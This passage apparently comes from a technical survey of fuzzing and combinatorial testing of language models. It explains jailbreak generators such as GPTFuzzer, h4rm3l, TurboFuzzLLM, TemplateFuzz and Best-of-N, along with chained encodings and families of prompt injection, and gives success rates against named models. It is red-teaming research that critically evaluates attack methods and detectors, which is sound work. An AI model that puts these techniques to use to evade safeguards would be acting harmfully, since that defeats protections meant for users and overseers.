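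Burp's two gains at strength 4 are doubtful. Both tools counted an attack as successful if the string came back unchanged in the page. In one case, Burp flagged two of 53,707 strings, and at least one was a false alarm because the application had put an escaping character in front of it. In the other, Burp flagged 8,997 strings, about a sixth of the total, after flagging none of the 4,876 strings at strength 3. If a sixth of all strings really succeeded, Burp should have flagged hundreds at strength 3. ZAP flagged none in that case at any strength, so a measurement error seems likely.

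The 345 strings did about as well as the 53,707, but pair coverage may have contributed little to this result. In one typical field, Burp flagged 11% or 12% of the strings at every strength. At that rate, a hundred strings chosen at random from the same slots would almost certainly include one that Burp flags. The case study is good evidence for dividing attacks into slots, but it only weakly supports using a covering array.

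Simos reports a fairer comparison from unfinished work, which looked for cases where some software accepts a website's identity certificate and other software rejects it. An earlier method had found eight kinds of disagreement with 500,000 randomly assembled certificates. Covering arrays found three kinds with 23 certificates and six with 1,670, which is about 300 times fewer certificates than the earlier method used.

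Garn, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorially XSSing Web Application Firewalls*, compared combinatorial attack strings with conventional ones against several firewalls. The combinatorial strings did as well or better in almost all cases, and most of the firewalls' rule sets let at least one through.

### Prompts as rows of an array

The calendar line with the instruction to email a greeting to a stranger could also have ten factors with two options each. The sender might phrase it as a request or a reminder, write it as a sentence or a list, use English or French, and put it at the start or end of the description. With six more choices like these, 13 versions of the line would cover all 960 combinations of options for any three factors. These versions are easy to build, but covering every combination guarantees much less here than it did for switches.

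A covering array's guarantee holds only for the factors the tester lists. If the assistant's response depends on the input's tone and the tester didn't list tone, the array doesn't cover it, whatever its strength. The same limit applies to programs that parse their input, but their code or the format's specification suggests which properties matter. A language model has no readable branch conditions, so the tester has to guess the factors. Without such conditions, the best explanation for why software faults involve few factors also doesn't apply to models.

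The levels are also less definite. "French" stands for any number of French sentences, and a test uses one of them. Kuhn and colleagues make the same simplification when they group a continuous variable's values into classes and test one value from each. This is often reasonable for a length or a temperature, but it is risky for sentences, because two French versions of the calendar line may get different responses.

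A further difficulty is that the failure being tested for, a successful attack, often needs all its parts to work together. When high power and a 20-minute timer crash an oven, the other settings usually make no difference, so any row with that pair will expose the fault. But if the assistant ignores every line written as a list, rows with lists can't show whether the other features work, and the remaining rows may not cover all combinations of those features. XSS strings have the same problem when the ending doesn't match the opening.

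An ordinary covering array also doesn't account for the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues use sequence covering arrays for tests where events follow one another, such as the turns of a conversation. Six events have 720 possible orders, and ten of these are enough to include every order of any three events.

### What combined changes do to models

Early work on neural networks used parts of the model as factors. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treated each neuron as a factor with two levels, active and inactive, and generated images to cover pairs of neurons in small networks that read handwritten digits. Later research on other networks found that covering more neurons doesn't reliably find more defects. Two studies from 2026 instead use changes to the input as factors, which is closer to how someone would test prompts.

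Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, asked whether tests with one or two changes to an input can predict the results with three or four. Suppose an image classifier gets 90% of images right when they are blurred, 80% when they are darkened and 70% when they are stretched. If the changes act independently, it should get about $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 50\%$ right when all three apply. They often don't, so TestifAI learns from data how the changes combine.

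Three kinds of change at six severities each (including zero) give 216 configurations, of which 91 involve at most two changes. TestifAI runs these 91 and trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the results for the other 125. Arif and colleagues tested this on four image tasks and one language task, in which the small model RoBERTa classifies whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an aggregate error of less than 7% with 60% to 80% fewer model calls, although the reduction on the language task was 58%. Predictions were worse where all three changes were severe, with an error of up to 11 percentage points.

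This suggests that low-order interactions explain much of how models respond to ordinary noise, at least on average. But a tester looking for attacks wants to know whether any particular input fails, which an average can hide. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much an average hides in four small open models that answer questions about images. It used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors. Each came in four strengths, so every question had 20 changed images, 20 changed texts and 400 combinations of the two.

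Wan and Wang then looked only at the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. For two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26% of the questions for one model and 29% for the other failed in at least one combination. In one case, a mild blur and a few misread letters each left the answer unchanged, but together they changed it from black to brown.

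They also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found for the two Qwen models.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that broke other models most often | 80% | 80% |

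The covering arrays did better than random choice, worse than a simple rule of thumb, and much worse than experience with other models, because of how Wan and Wang defined the factors. They used four: the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength. The failure with the blur and the misread letters depends on all four, so a pairwise array includes it only by chance. If they had instead used two factors, with the 20 changed images as levels of one and the 20 changed texts as levels of the other, the same failure would be a 2-way interaction. A pairwise array would have to include it, but covering all pairs would take all 400 tests. A 2-way guarantee therefore means little unless the factors are known.

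Neither study involved an attacker, since blur and typing errors happen by accident. A wrong answer about a picture is also a different failure from an agent sending an email to a stranger, and the models were far smaller than the ones behind current agents. Records of what worked on earlier models were a better guide than even coverage, and this result seems the most likely to apply to attacks on agents because it doesn't depend on the kind of change made to the input.

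### When the same test gives different results

Each test in a covering array needs to run only once because ordinary software usually gives the same result every time. Wan and Wang came close to this consistency by having their models always choose the most probable next token. When they reran the tests that the two Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests became failures. Agents in normal use vary more from run to run.

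Suppose that three features of the calendar line, when they occur together, make the assistant send the email in 10% of runs, and that the other seven features make no difference. One of the 13 tests is sure to contain all three, but a single run of that test will probably show nothing. As with ASR@k, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.9^n$. For this to reach 90%,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.9} \approx 21.9,$$

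so the tester needs 22 runs. Nobody knows beforehand which test matters, so all 13 need 22 runs each, or 286 in total. If the success rate is 1%, each test needs 230 runs and the total is 2,990, nearly three times the number of full combinations that the array was meant to avoid.

With this many runs, the array also loses most of its advantage over chance. A random combination contains the three features one time in eight, so it succeeds with probability $0.1/8 = 0.0125$. Across 286 random combinations, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9875^{286}$, or about 97%.

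A tester can run 22 different arrays once each instead of repeating the same 13 tests 22 times. Swapping two columns of an array, or exchanging yes and no throughout a column, gives another array with the same coverage. The 286 runs are still guaranteed to try every three-way setting at least 22 times, but they include many more versions of the line. If one of the other seven features matters, the varied runs are much more likely to reveal it.

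## Templates and composed transformations for prompts

A covering array lists which features each prompt should combine but does not contain the text of the prompts. The nearest equivalent to a grammar for writing them is a set of rules for building attacks. The simplest rules are templates, and more flexible ones are functions that turn one prompt into another and can run in sequence.

### Templates with slots

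A template is fixed text with slots for the parts that vary, as in this harmless one:

```
prompt ::= "You are a " role ". " question " Answer in " format "."
```

A template with slots for a role, a question and a format produces 60 prompts from 3 roles, 5 questions and 4 formats. It is a grammar with one long rule and no recursion, like the XSS strings with slots.

*FuzzLLM* (2023) describes a generator that builds jailbreaks from templates. Each template has a slot for a forbidden question and a slot for a "constraint", a feature taken from jailbreaks that had worked before. The three basic kinds of template are role play, limits on the form of the answer, and orders to drop restrictions. A combined template has a single question slot and a constraint slot for each kind it combines, which makes $2^3 - 1 = 7$ kinds in all. A language model rewords the templates for variety, and a program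 fills the slots.

Eight models from 2023 each received 300 prompts of every kind. The table shows the ASR for two of them.

| Kind of template | GPT-4 | ChatGLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 5% | 77% |
| Limits on the answer | 6% | 37% |
| Orders to drop restrictions | 4% | 49% |
| Role play + limits | 38% | 55% |
| Role play + orders | 13% | 55% |
| Orders + limits | 9% | 79% |
| All three | 18% | 79% |

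On GPT-4, combining role play with limits on the answer worked far better than using either alone, but adding the third element halved the success rate. On ChatGLM2, both pairs that included role play did worse than role play alone. The rates are out of date, since newer models have long replaced all eight tested, but they show that adding an element can weaken an attack.

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) also works with jailbreak templates, but has a language model rewrite them in a mutation loop, the subject of the next section.

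### Chains and how fast they multiply

A transformation is a function that takes text and returns text. Suppose $f$ reverses the order of the words and $g$ puts "Note:" in front. Applying $f$ and then $g$ to "list the guests" gives "Note: guests the list". Applying $g$ first gives "guests the list Note:". Because order matters, $m$ transformations give $m^L$ chains of $L$ steps, or $m(m-1)\cdots(m-L+1)$ if none may repeat. With 20 transformations the numbers are:

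| Steps in the chain | Repeats allowed | No repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 380 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6,840 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 116,280 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 1,860,480 |

If each transformation had ten settings, there would be 8 million three-step chains instead of 8,000. But many chains produce the same text. For example, reversing the words twice restores the original, and two ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet give the same result in either order.

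Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 transformations, including ciphers, Morse code and wrapping text in JSON. Each has an inverse, a function $f^{-1}$ with $f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$ for any text $s$, give or take details such as capital letters. To undo a chain, a program applies the inverses in reverse order:

$$g = f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1, \qquad g^{-1} = f_1^{-1} \circ f_2^{-1} \circ f_3^{-1}.$$

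A tester can ask the model to answer in an encoded form and have a program decode the answer for the judge. Transformations only make sense in certain orders. Steps that work on words, such as reversing them, must come before conversion to binary, which leaves no words to work on, and formats such as JSON come last. These rules still allow thousands of chains of two or three steps.

Huang drew 25 chains of transformations at random for each of 320 harmful requests. On five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, at least one of the 25 draws succeeded for between 83.8% and 91.2% of requests (the ASR@25). The attack is repeated sampling, because no draw depends on the model's earlier replies, though Huang calls it adaptive. A single draw seldom worked, but if all requests were equally hard, a 7% chance of success per draw would be enough to break 84% of them in 25 draws.

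Trying each of the 20 transformations once, without chaining, did about as well. A random chain was therefore roughly as strong as a single encoding, and chaining helped by producing many more different attempts. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Over 25 independent attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies would count about 40% of requests as broken even if none were.

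### h4rm3l

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, turned chains of transformations into a small programming language. A program in h4rm3l is a Python expression that applies ready-made steps, called primitives, one after another. Some primitives encode the text or delete random characters, and others call a helper model to translate or rephrase it. Two are generic: one adds any chosen text before and after the prompt, and the other runs any Python function on it. A harmless program might look like this in simplified notation:

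```
reverse_words  ->  add_prefix("Note: ")  ->  drop_characters(p = 0.05, seed = 1)
```

The tester applies a program $p$, which contains no request of its own, to a request $x$ and sends the result, $p(x)$, to the target model. A judge counts the attempt as a success only if the reply is harmful and on topic.

A synthesizer searches for programs with a high ASR. It starts with a pool of 22 published attacks, rewritten in h4rm3l. In each round, it

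1. picks 15 programs from the pool as examples
2. has a helper model write 20 new programs based on them
3. discards any that are not valid h4rm3l
4. tests each remaining program on five requests
5. adds those that score above the pool's average.

Choosing examples in step 1 is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others. Doumbouya and colleagues compared random choice with two rules that draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each example from a beta distribution and use these numbers to weight the choice.

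The first rule uses the example's own score $s$ and the round number $t$:

$$\text{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\; \lambda t (1-s)\big).$$

The mean is $s$, and the spread narrows with each round at a rate set by the constant $\lambda$. For an example that scores 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.15 when $\lambda t = 10$ and 0.05 when $\lambda t = 100$. Weak examples therefore have a fair chance early on and a much smaller chance later.

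The second rule ignores the example's own score and uses the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of its offspring, the programs that the helper model wrote with that example in view:

$$\text{Beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,\; 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - s_i)\Big).$$

An example with three offspring that scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 gets Beta(2.6, 2.4), with a mean of 0.52. This rule can favour a mediocre program whose offspring score well. However, all 15 examples in a round get credit for the same offspring, so it takes many rounds to tell which ones helped.

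Both rules beat random choice in attacks on GPT-4o, and the first was the most efficient. By the tenth round, its 20 best programs had an average score above 80%. When the synthesizer could use only the two generic primitives, this average was still below 70% after 80 rounds. The generic primitives can express every transformation in the language, so the ready-made ones helped by giving the helper model good building blocks.

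Doumbouya and colleagues then ran the first rule against five more models and tested the ten best programs for each of the six targets on 50 requests. The highest ASR was

- 94% on GPT-4o
- 90% on Llama 3 70B
- 88% on GPT-3.5
- 82% on Claude 3 Haiku
- 74% on Llama 3 8B
- 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The researchers report success rates 10 percentage points above the best published attack on GPT-3.5 and 32 to 50 points above it on the other five models. The two Claude figures aren't comparable with the rest, because Anthropic had noticed the traffic and added filters to the researchers' account. The judge matched the human consensus on 78% of a sample of replies, compared with 93% for individual humans.

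Scores from the search are too high. A program that works half the time will succeed on all five test requests one time in 32, so a search that tries many programs and keeps the best will keep some that succeeded by luck. On Llama 3 8B, the top 20 programs averaged more than 80% during the search, but the best of those retested on 50 requests reached only 74%.

Programs with more primitives had a higher ASR on average, but this may be an effect of the search rather than of length. The search builds on its own successes, so later programs would tend to score higher whatever their length. If they were also longer, length would correlate with ASR even without contributing to it. Very similar programs also had very different success rates, and programs written for one model often failed on another, although most of the best ones worked well on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

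### Old attacks on newer models

All six of those targets date from 2024 or earlier. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 47 published jailbreaks, including h4rm3l, as programs with a common interface and had a coding agent revise them. Against four more recent models, the originals averaged an ASR of 18.8% and the revised versions 47.3%, with the revised h4rm3l reaching 75.5%. On new requests and seven models, three of which the agent had not used for its revisions, the revised h4rm3l averaged 66.3%. Its ASR still varied widely by target, from 28% on Gemini 3.8 Flash to 98% on GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M3.

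The agent also combined pairs of attacks, which raised the ASR by an average of 10.7 points over the stronger attack in each pair. This was measured on the same four models whose replies had guided the agent, so it probably overstates the gain on other models. Ma and colleagues chose the pairs with h4rm3l's offspring rule, reasoning that a middling attack may contain a part that works well in others.

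A RedDarwin program can also query the target, read the reply and choose its next step accordingly, which allows multi-turn attacks. A h4rm3l program cannot do this because it only transforms text, and it finishes before the target replies.

### Comparing families of injection

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compares ten families of prompt injection, with 25 handwritten prompts in each. The prompts target an assistant that should answer only questions about email and is protected by a filter with three levels. The first blocks listed keywords. The second adds patterns for role play, encoded text and changes of topic, and the third adds rules meant to detect the intent behind a prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each level.

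| Family | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised text | 84% | 72% | 76% |
| Instruction split into fragments | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| Flattery and promised rewards | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| False signal that the task is done | 52% | 36% | 32% |
| Threats | 48% | 48% | 32% |
| Fictional framing | 64% | 36% | 28% |
| Direct order to override | 36% | 24% | 24% |
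| Instruction wrapped in a data format | 24% | 24% | 16% |
| Assigned persona | 68% | 28% | 12% |

Wang counts a prompt as successful once it passes the filter, and the assistant behind the filter is a rule-based simulation, so these figures don't show whether a real model would obey. With no filter, every family scores 100% by definition. The experiment is closer to the firewall tests on SQL than to an attack on a language model, because disguised text passes when fixed patterns don't match it. A real model might fail to decode the text, or decode it and refuse.

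The ranking is also rough. With 25 prompts per family, a measured rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 89%. Level 3 is supposed to apply all of level 2's checks and more, so it shouldn't let more prompts through, yet in the top row 19 disguised prompts passed level 3 and only 18 passed level 2. Wang attributes the increase to the model's ability to decode text that the filter can't, but that ability doesn't affect what the filter lets through.

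AttackEval's most striking number is a 97.6% success rate for disguised text combined with an emotional appeal. Wang did not measure it. It comes from a formula for two families with success rates $P_A$ and $P_B$,

$$\text{ASR}_{A \oplus B} = P_A + P_B - P_A P_B + \varepsilon_{AB},$$

where $\varepsilon_{AB}$ is an assumed bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 for families that complement each other. With rates of 0.76 and 0.44, the first three terms give 0.866 and the bonus supplies the remaining 0.11.

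Those three terms are the probability that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. But a combined prompt is a single attempt, and one element can expose or garble the other. FuzzLLM measured rates for three pairs on eight models, which allows a rough check of the formula. In 18 of the 24 cases, the pair did worse than the formula predicts even without a bonus, and the differences ranged from 34 points below the prediction to 27 points above it. FuzzLLM tested models rather than filters and used different kinds of attack, so this doesn't refute Wang's figures for filters, but it is a good reason to test combinations rather than rely on the formula.

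### Rules for the attacker's moves

The hotel grammar describes what the target accepts, so the tester knows before running anything that a string built from it will parse. h4rm3l's rules instead describe the attacker's transformations, and they guarantee only that $p(x)$ is text if $p$ is a valid program. Because a language model accepts any text, this guarantee doesn't help the tester predict whether the target will understand the result or obey it.

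In *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), a language model goes through a set of sample programs once and marks expressions with their types and the variables in scope. The fuzzer then replaces an expression with a new one of the same type. These types belong to the target's own language, so they help the new program pass the compiler's checks. By contrast, the `role` slot in a prompt template restricts only what the tester writes, and the target has no corresponding rule.

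A transformed prompt can fail because the model doesn't recover its meaning, or because the model recovers the meaning and refuses. Doumbouya and colleagues' judge has a separate label, "unclear", for replies that neither refuse nor address the request. Each further encoding makes a request harder to recognise as forbidden but also harder to read, so the best length for a chain depends on how well the target model decodes. Huang's inverses guarantee only that a program can recover the text, so the tester has to run the prompt to find out whether the target model can.

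Coverage is similarly less informative for a language model than for a parser. Rule coverage of the hotel grammar also measures how many of the parser's rules the tests have exercised. A tester whose h4rm3l programs use every primitive still knows little about which of the model's behaviours those programs have reached. A longer list, such as the PIAtlas taxonomy of injection techniques, has the same limitation.

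### The case for a shared notation

A notation for transformations is still useful because it makes attacks reproducible and comparable. A h4rm3l program can run unchanged on other requests and other models, whereas a finished prompt is tied to the request it was written for. Primitives that involve chance take the random seed as a parameter, so another tester can generate exactly the same text. Primitives that call a helper model lack this guarantee, because their output changes with the helper.

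*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how well attacks work after translation into a common form. The researchers had coding agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into modules with one interface, eight of them from the paper's text alone, and ran each under its original conditions. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.26 points higher than published, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points. The procedure also biases the results upward, because modules that fell more than 10 points short got another round of repairs and those that overshot did not.

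Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, which removes two common reasons why published rates differ. Differences in settings remain a third reason, because each attack kept the settings from its own paper. Some attacks query the target repeatedly, while others send a single prompt.

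## Fuzzing language models by mutation

A mutation fuzzer starts from existing inputs instead of building each one from rules, as grammars and chains of transformations do. It makes small changes to these inputs and uses the results to decide what to change next. Ordinary programs provide a feedback signal that language models don't, so a fuzzer for models needs a replacement.

### The coverage-guided loop

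AFL, a fuzzer from 2013, popularised the usual design, and the AFL++ fuzzer from the ELFuzz experiments descends from it. AFL adds a recorder to the branches in the target's code, which are the points where the program can go more than one way. It then repeats four steps:

1. choose a seed from a pool
2. mutate it, for example by flipping bits or copying a block of bytes
3. run the target on the mutant and record which branches it takes
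4. add the mutant to the pool if it reached a branch that no earlier input had reached.

The fourth step gives the fuzzer credit for partial progress. Suppose the hotel site's lexer recognises `AND` by comparing one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A random three-byte input is correct one time in 16.8 million. But once a mutant begins with A, the lexer moves on to its second comparison, which is new code, and the fuzzer keeps that mutant as a seed. If each mutation sets one of the three bytes to a random value, it has a 1 in 768 chance of fixing the next byte. A fuzzer that always mutates its newest seed therefore needs about 2,300 mutants on average to find the whole word. (If the lexer compared the whole word in a single step, no mutant could be partly right and this help would disappear.)

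A language model has almost no branches of this kind. It multiplies the numbers that represent a prompt by its weights, following the same code whether the prompt asks for a cake recipe or for something forbidden. The code may branch on things like prompt length, but a few ordinary prompts would cover most of those branches, and the fuzzer would then stop finding anything to keep. Whether the model refuses or answers depends on the values of the numbers, which branch coverage doesn't record. The software around an agent does branch, and some fuzzers use the agent's sequence of tool calls as feedback.

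### Jailbreak templates as seeds

*GPTFUZZER* keeps AFL's loop and uses the success of an attack as feedback. Its seeds are 77 jailbreak templates that people wrote and shared online. ChatGPT mutates a template by writing a new one in the same style, merging it with another, adding text at the start, shortening it, or rephrasing it. The fuzzer puts a harmful question in the template's slot and sends the prompt to the target, and a small classifier decides whether the reply complied. The fuzzer adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest.

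The classifier's feedback is much coarser than AFL's. A template that turns a flat refusal into a partial one is arguably progress, but the classifier counts both as failures, so the fuzzer discards it. The fuzzer can give partial credit only when the tester runs a template on many questions, because the share of questions on which the template succeeds can then serve as a score.

Seed choice is another bandit problem, as in h4rm3l. The simplest rule in GPTFuzzer that learns from results picks the seed with the highest value of

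$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward, $n$ is how often the fuzzer has chosen it, $N$ is the number of rounds so far, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. After 100 rounds with $c = 0.5$, a seed with 50 tries and an average reward of 0.3 scores 0.51, while one with 2 tries and an average of 0.2 scores 1.08. The fuzzer therefore picks the second.

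A fuzzer using this rule can still spend too long on the descendants of one early success. GPTFuzzer's main method therefore stores the templates in a tree, with each mutant below its parent. To choose a seed, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score. At each step it may stop early, so older templates can still be chosen. It also gives a smaller reward for a success the deeper the seed is in the tree, which discourages long lines of descent.

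In results that are now dated, *GPTFUZZER* reports success rates above 90% on both the 2023 version of ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, even when the search started from templates that had failed. There was little to improve on ChatGPT, where the best handwritten template already succeeded on 99 of 100 questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of the 77 handwritten templates succeeded on 20 questions, and 47 succeeded on none. The same researchers presented the method again in 2024 under the name LLM-Fuzzer.

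### Spending fewer queries on bad templates

Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboFuzzLLM*, describe two kinds of waste in GPTFuzzer. Its templates often broke the same questions as before, and it tried each template on every question even when the template was clearly useless. Their own fuzzer uses Q-learning to choose mutations. It keeps a value $Q(s,m)$ for each mutation $m$ and each original template $s$, and updates it after each use:

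$$Q(s,m) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,m) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s,a)\right).$$

The reward $r$ is the mutant's success rate on the questions, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Suppose a mutation has a value of 0.10, the best mutation for the same original has a value of 0.20, and the new mutant succeeds on 30% of the questions. The mutation's value then rises to $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times (0.30 + 0.02) = 0.188$. Mutations with higher values are picked more often, but at least a fifth of the choices are random. A similar rule, without the state $s$, replaces the tree search for choosing templates.

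Goel and colleagues also added five mutations. One shows a language model an original template beside a successful descendant and asks it to make the same change to another template. The fuzzer first tries the original templates unchanged. It stops testing any template once the number of consecutive failures reaches a tenth of the number of questions.

They tested which of these changes mattered on GPT-4o, with 200 harmful questions and 4,000 queries in total:

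| Version | Questions broken |
|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| No warm-up | 93% |
| Random choice of mutations | 75% |
| Tree search for templates | 72% |
| No new mutations | 54% |
| No giving up early | 31% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
| GPTFuzzer with 20,000 queries | 69% |

The most valuable change, giving up early on useless templates, involves no learning. The fuzzer uses 200 queries on a useless template if it tries it on every question and 20 if it gives up early, so it can try ten times as many useless templates with the same query budget. The 31% probably overstates the effect a little, because without this rule the warm-up can use much of the budget on the original templates. Removing both gave 42%.

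The successful prompts can also be used as training data for a defence. Goel and colleagues paired 1,171 of them with safe replies and fine-tuned the small open model Gemma 7B on the pairs. The share of questions that a new run of the fuzzer could break fell from 100% to 26%. Replaying the old templates on a second set of questions gave a 35% success rate, but 971 of the training prompts came from that set, so this figure is weak evidence about new attacks. The researchers don't report whether the fine-tuned model also refused more harmless requests.

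### Mutating the chat format

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates the chat template around a harmful question without changing the question itself. It varies the system message, the earlier turns, the role labels, the markers between turns, and the text that starts the reply. A language model generates candidate replacements.

A badly damaged format can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense. The fuzzer therefore also measures the model's accuracy on 1,140 ordinary exam questions. Its score for mutation rule $i$ is

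$$c_1 J_i + (1-c_1)A_i + c_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $J_i$ is the rule's record of successful attacks, $A_i$ is the accuracy with its templates, $t$ is the round, and $n_i$ is how often the fuzzer has used the rule. With $c_1 = 0.2$, accuracy counts four times as much as attack success. The last term favours neglected rules, as in GPTFuzzer, and its weight shrinks during the run.

On twelve open-weight models, the best single template succeeded on an average of 90.5% of 520 harmful requests. For 98.2% of the requests, at least one of the best five templates succeeded, with a small average loss of accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, the unmodified format succeeded on none of the requests. Choosing seeds and rules at random produced a template that succeeded on 74.0%, and the guided search reached 95.6%. Most of the effect on that model therefore came from the mutations rather than the guided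 search.

An attacker who can edit the chat template usually has the weights too, and could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The result is better evidence of how closely refusal training depends on the exact format than of the risk to hosted services. For hosted models, Shen and colleagues wrote the mutated format as plain text inside the prompt. In a preliminary test on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best five templates together succeeded on 90% of 100 requests on average, but the best single template succeeded on only 63%.

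Their comparison with other fuzzers also shows that the ranking can depend on whether the budget counts templates or queries. When each fuzzer could produce 100 templates, GPTFuzzer's best five succeeded on 89% of the requests and TurboFuzzLLM's on 84%, reversing the order that Goel and colleagues had found. Every template ran on all 520 requests, so TurboFuzzLLM probably gained nothing from its ability to stop templates early. When the limit was 100 queries per question on Llama-2-7B, TemplateFuzz succeeded on 47 of 50 questions, TurboFuzzLLM on 33 and GPTFuzzer on 15.

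### Neurons instead of branches

Another substitute for branch coverage looks inside the model. A neuron's activation changes with the prompt, so a tester can treat a strongly active neuron like a branch that the program has taken. For a set of prompts $S$ and a threshold $T$, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(S)=\frac{\left|\{\,n \in \mathcal{N} : a_n(x) > T \text{ for some } x \in S\,\}\right|}{|\mathcal{N}|},$$

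where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neurons and $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on prompt $x$.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this and four related measures on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They began with 1,500 ordinary queries, then added either 500 paraphrases of those queries or 500 jailbreaks. A useful measure should rise little for the paraphrases, which add nothing new, and more for the jailbreaks. The table gives the average rise in the attention layers, where the measures worked best.

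| Measure | What it counts | Paraphrases | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above a threshold | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | neurons that rank among the ten most active | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | distinct patterns of the most active neurons | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | clusters of similar layer outputs | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Neural coverage (NLC) | the spread of activations | 2.8% | 44.0% |

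Counting top-k patterns is useless here because nearly every prompt has its own pattern, so adding 500 prompts to 1,500 raises the count by a third regardless of their content. NLC seems the best on average, but adding jailbreaks raised it by anywhere from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on the smallest model. Zhou and colleagues prefer the first two measures, which were more consistent.

These coverage measures may not be responding to broken safeguards. Two of the four models had no safety training, so there were no refusals to get around, yet coverage still rose more for jailbreaks than for plain harmful questions. Jailbreaks often contain strange instructions and scenarios, which may be enough to activate unusual neurons. A set of 500 odd but harmless prompts would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

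In a small trial of coverage as feedback, GPT-4 rewrote jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B over five rounds. When the rewrites that added the most coverage became the next seeds, the search reached 32 successes by the fifth round, compared with 12 when seeds were chosen at random. Some of that lead may be luck, because the guided search was already ahead by 6 to 2 after the first round, apparently before coverage had been used to choose any seeds. The method also needs white-box access, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models.

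### Random characters and many tries

Most of these fuzzers mutate text at the level of meaning by having a language model rewrite it, which takes a model call and can change what the prompt asks for. Character-level mutation takes almost no compute, and light edits leave text that a model can still read. For example, a language model will probably list the guests if given "lsit teh gueSts", which a parser would reject. *GPTFUZZER* dismisses AFL's random edits because they tend to turn sentences into nonsense that is unlikely to work as a jailbreak, which is plausible for flipped bits but less so for lighter edits.

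*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that makes small random edits to a request by changing capital letters, shuffling letters within words and altering some characters. It sends one variant after another until the model gives a harmful reply or the budget runs out. Each variant starts from the original request, so the method keeps no pool of seeds and does not use failures to guide later edits. With up to 10,000 variants per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the text worked much better than sending the same text repeatedly.

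The success rate rose predictably with the number of tries $N$, roughly as

$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b}.$$

For example, if the left side halves with every tenfold increase in tries, an attack that succeeds on 25% of requests in 10 tries will succeed on 50% in 100, 71% in 1,000 and 84% in 10,000. A tester can therefore run a moderate number of tries and estimate the success rate of an attacker who makes many more. The slow rise also suggests that requests differ greatly in difficulty, as the injection cases did when CAISI's staff repeated their attacks.

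Random mutation works on language models, at least on those from 2024, but it is inefficient. TurboFuzzLLM needed about 20 queries for each question it got GPT-4o to answer, even though it started from published jailbreaks rather than a bare request. A service can also detect an account that sends thousands of scrambled copies of one harmful request. An attacker with many accounts or a private copy of the model is less likely to be caught.

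### Mutating known attacks to train a detector

Mutation can also produce training data for the filters in front of a model. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, describe a loop built at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. It starts from about 3,500 known attacks, from which GPT-4o writes new ones. A judge discards those that produce no harmful reply, and the loop can then mutate the rest in three ways:

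- wording, by paraphrasing
- surface, by changing capital letters, spacing and punctuation
- format, by wrapping the prompt in a structure such as Markdown.

The loop passes the mutated prompts to a detector, a small classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. It can use the attacks the detector missed as seeds for the next round, and it periodically retrains the detector. Harmless prompts go through the same mutations so that the detector doesn't learn to treat odd formatting as a sign of attack.

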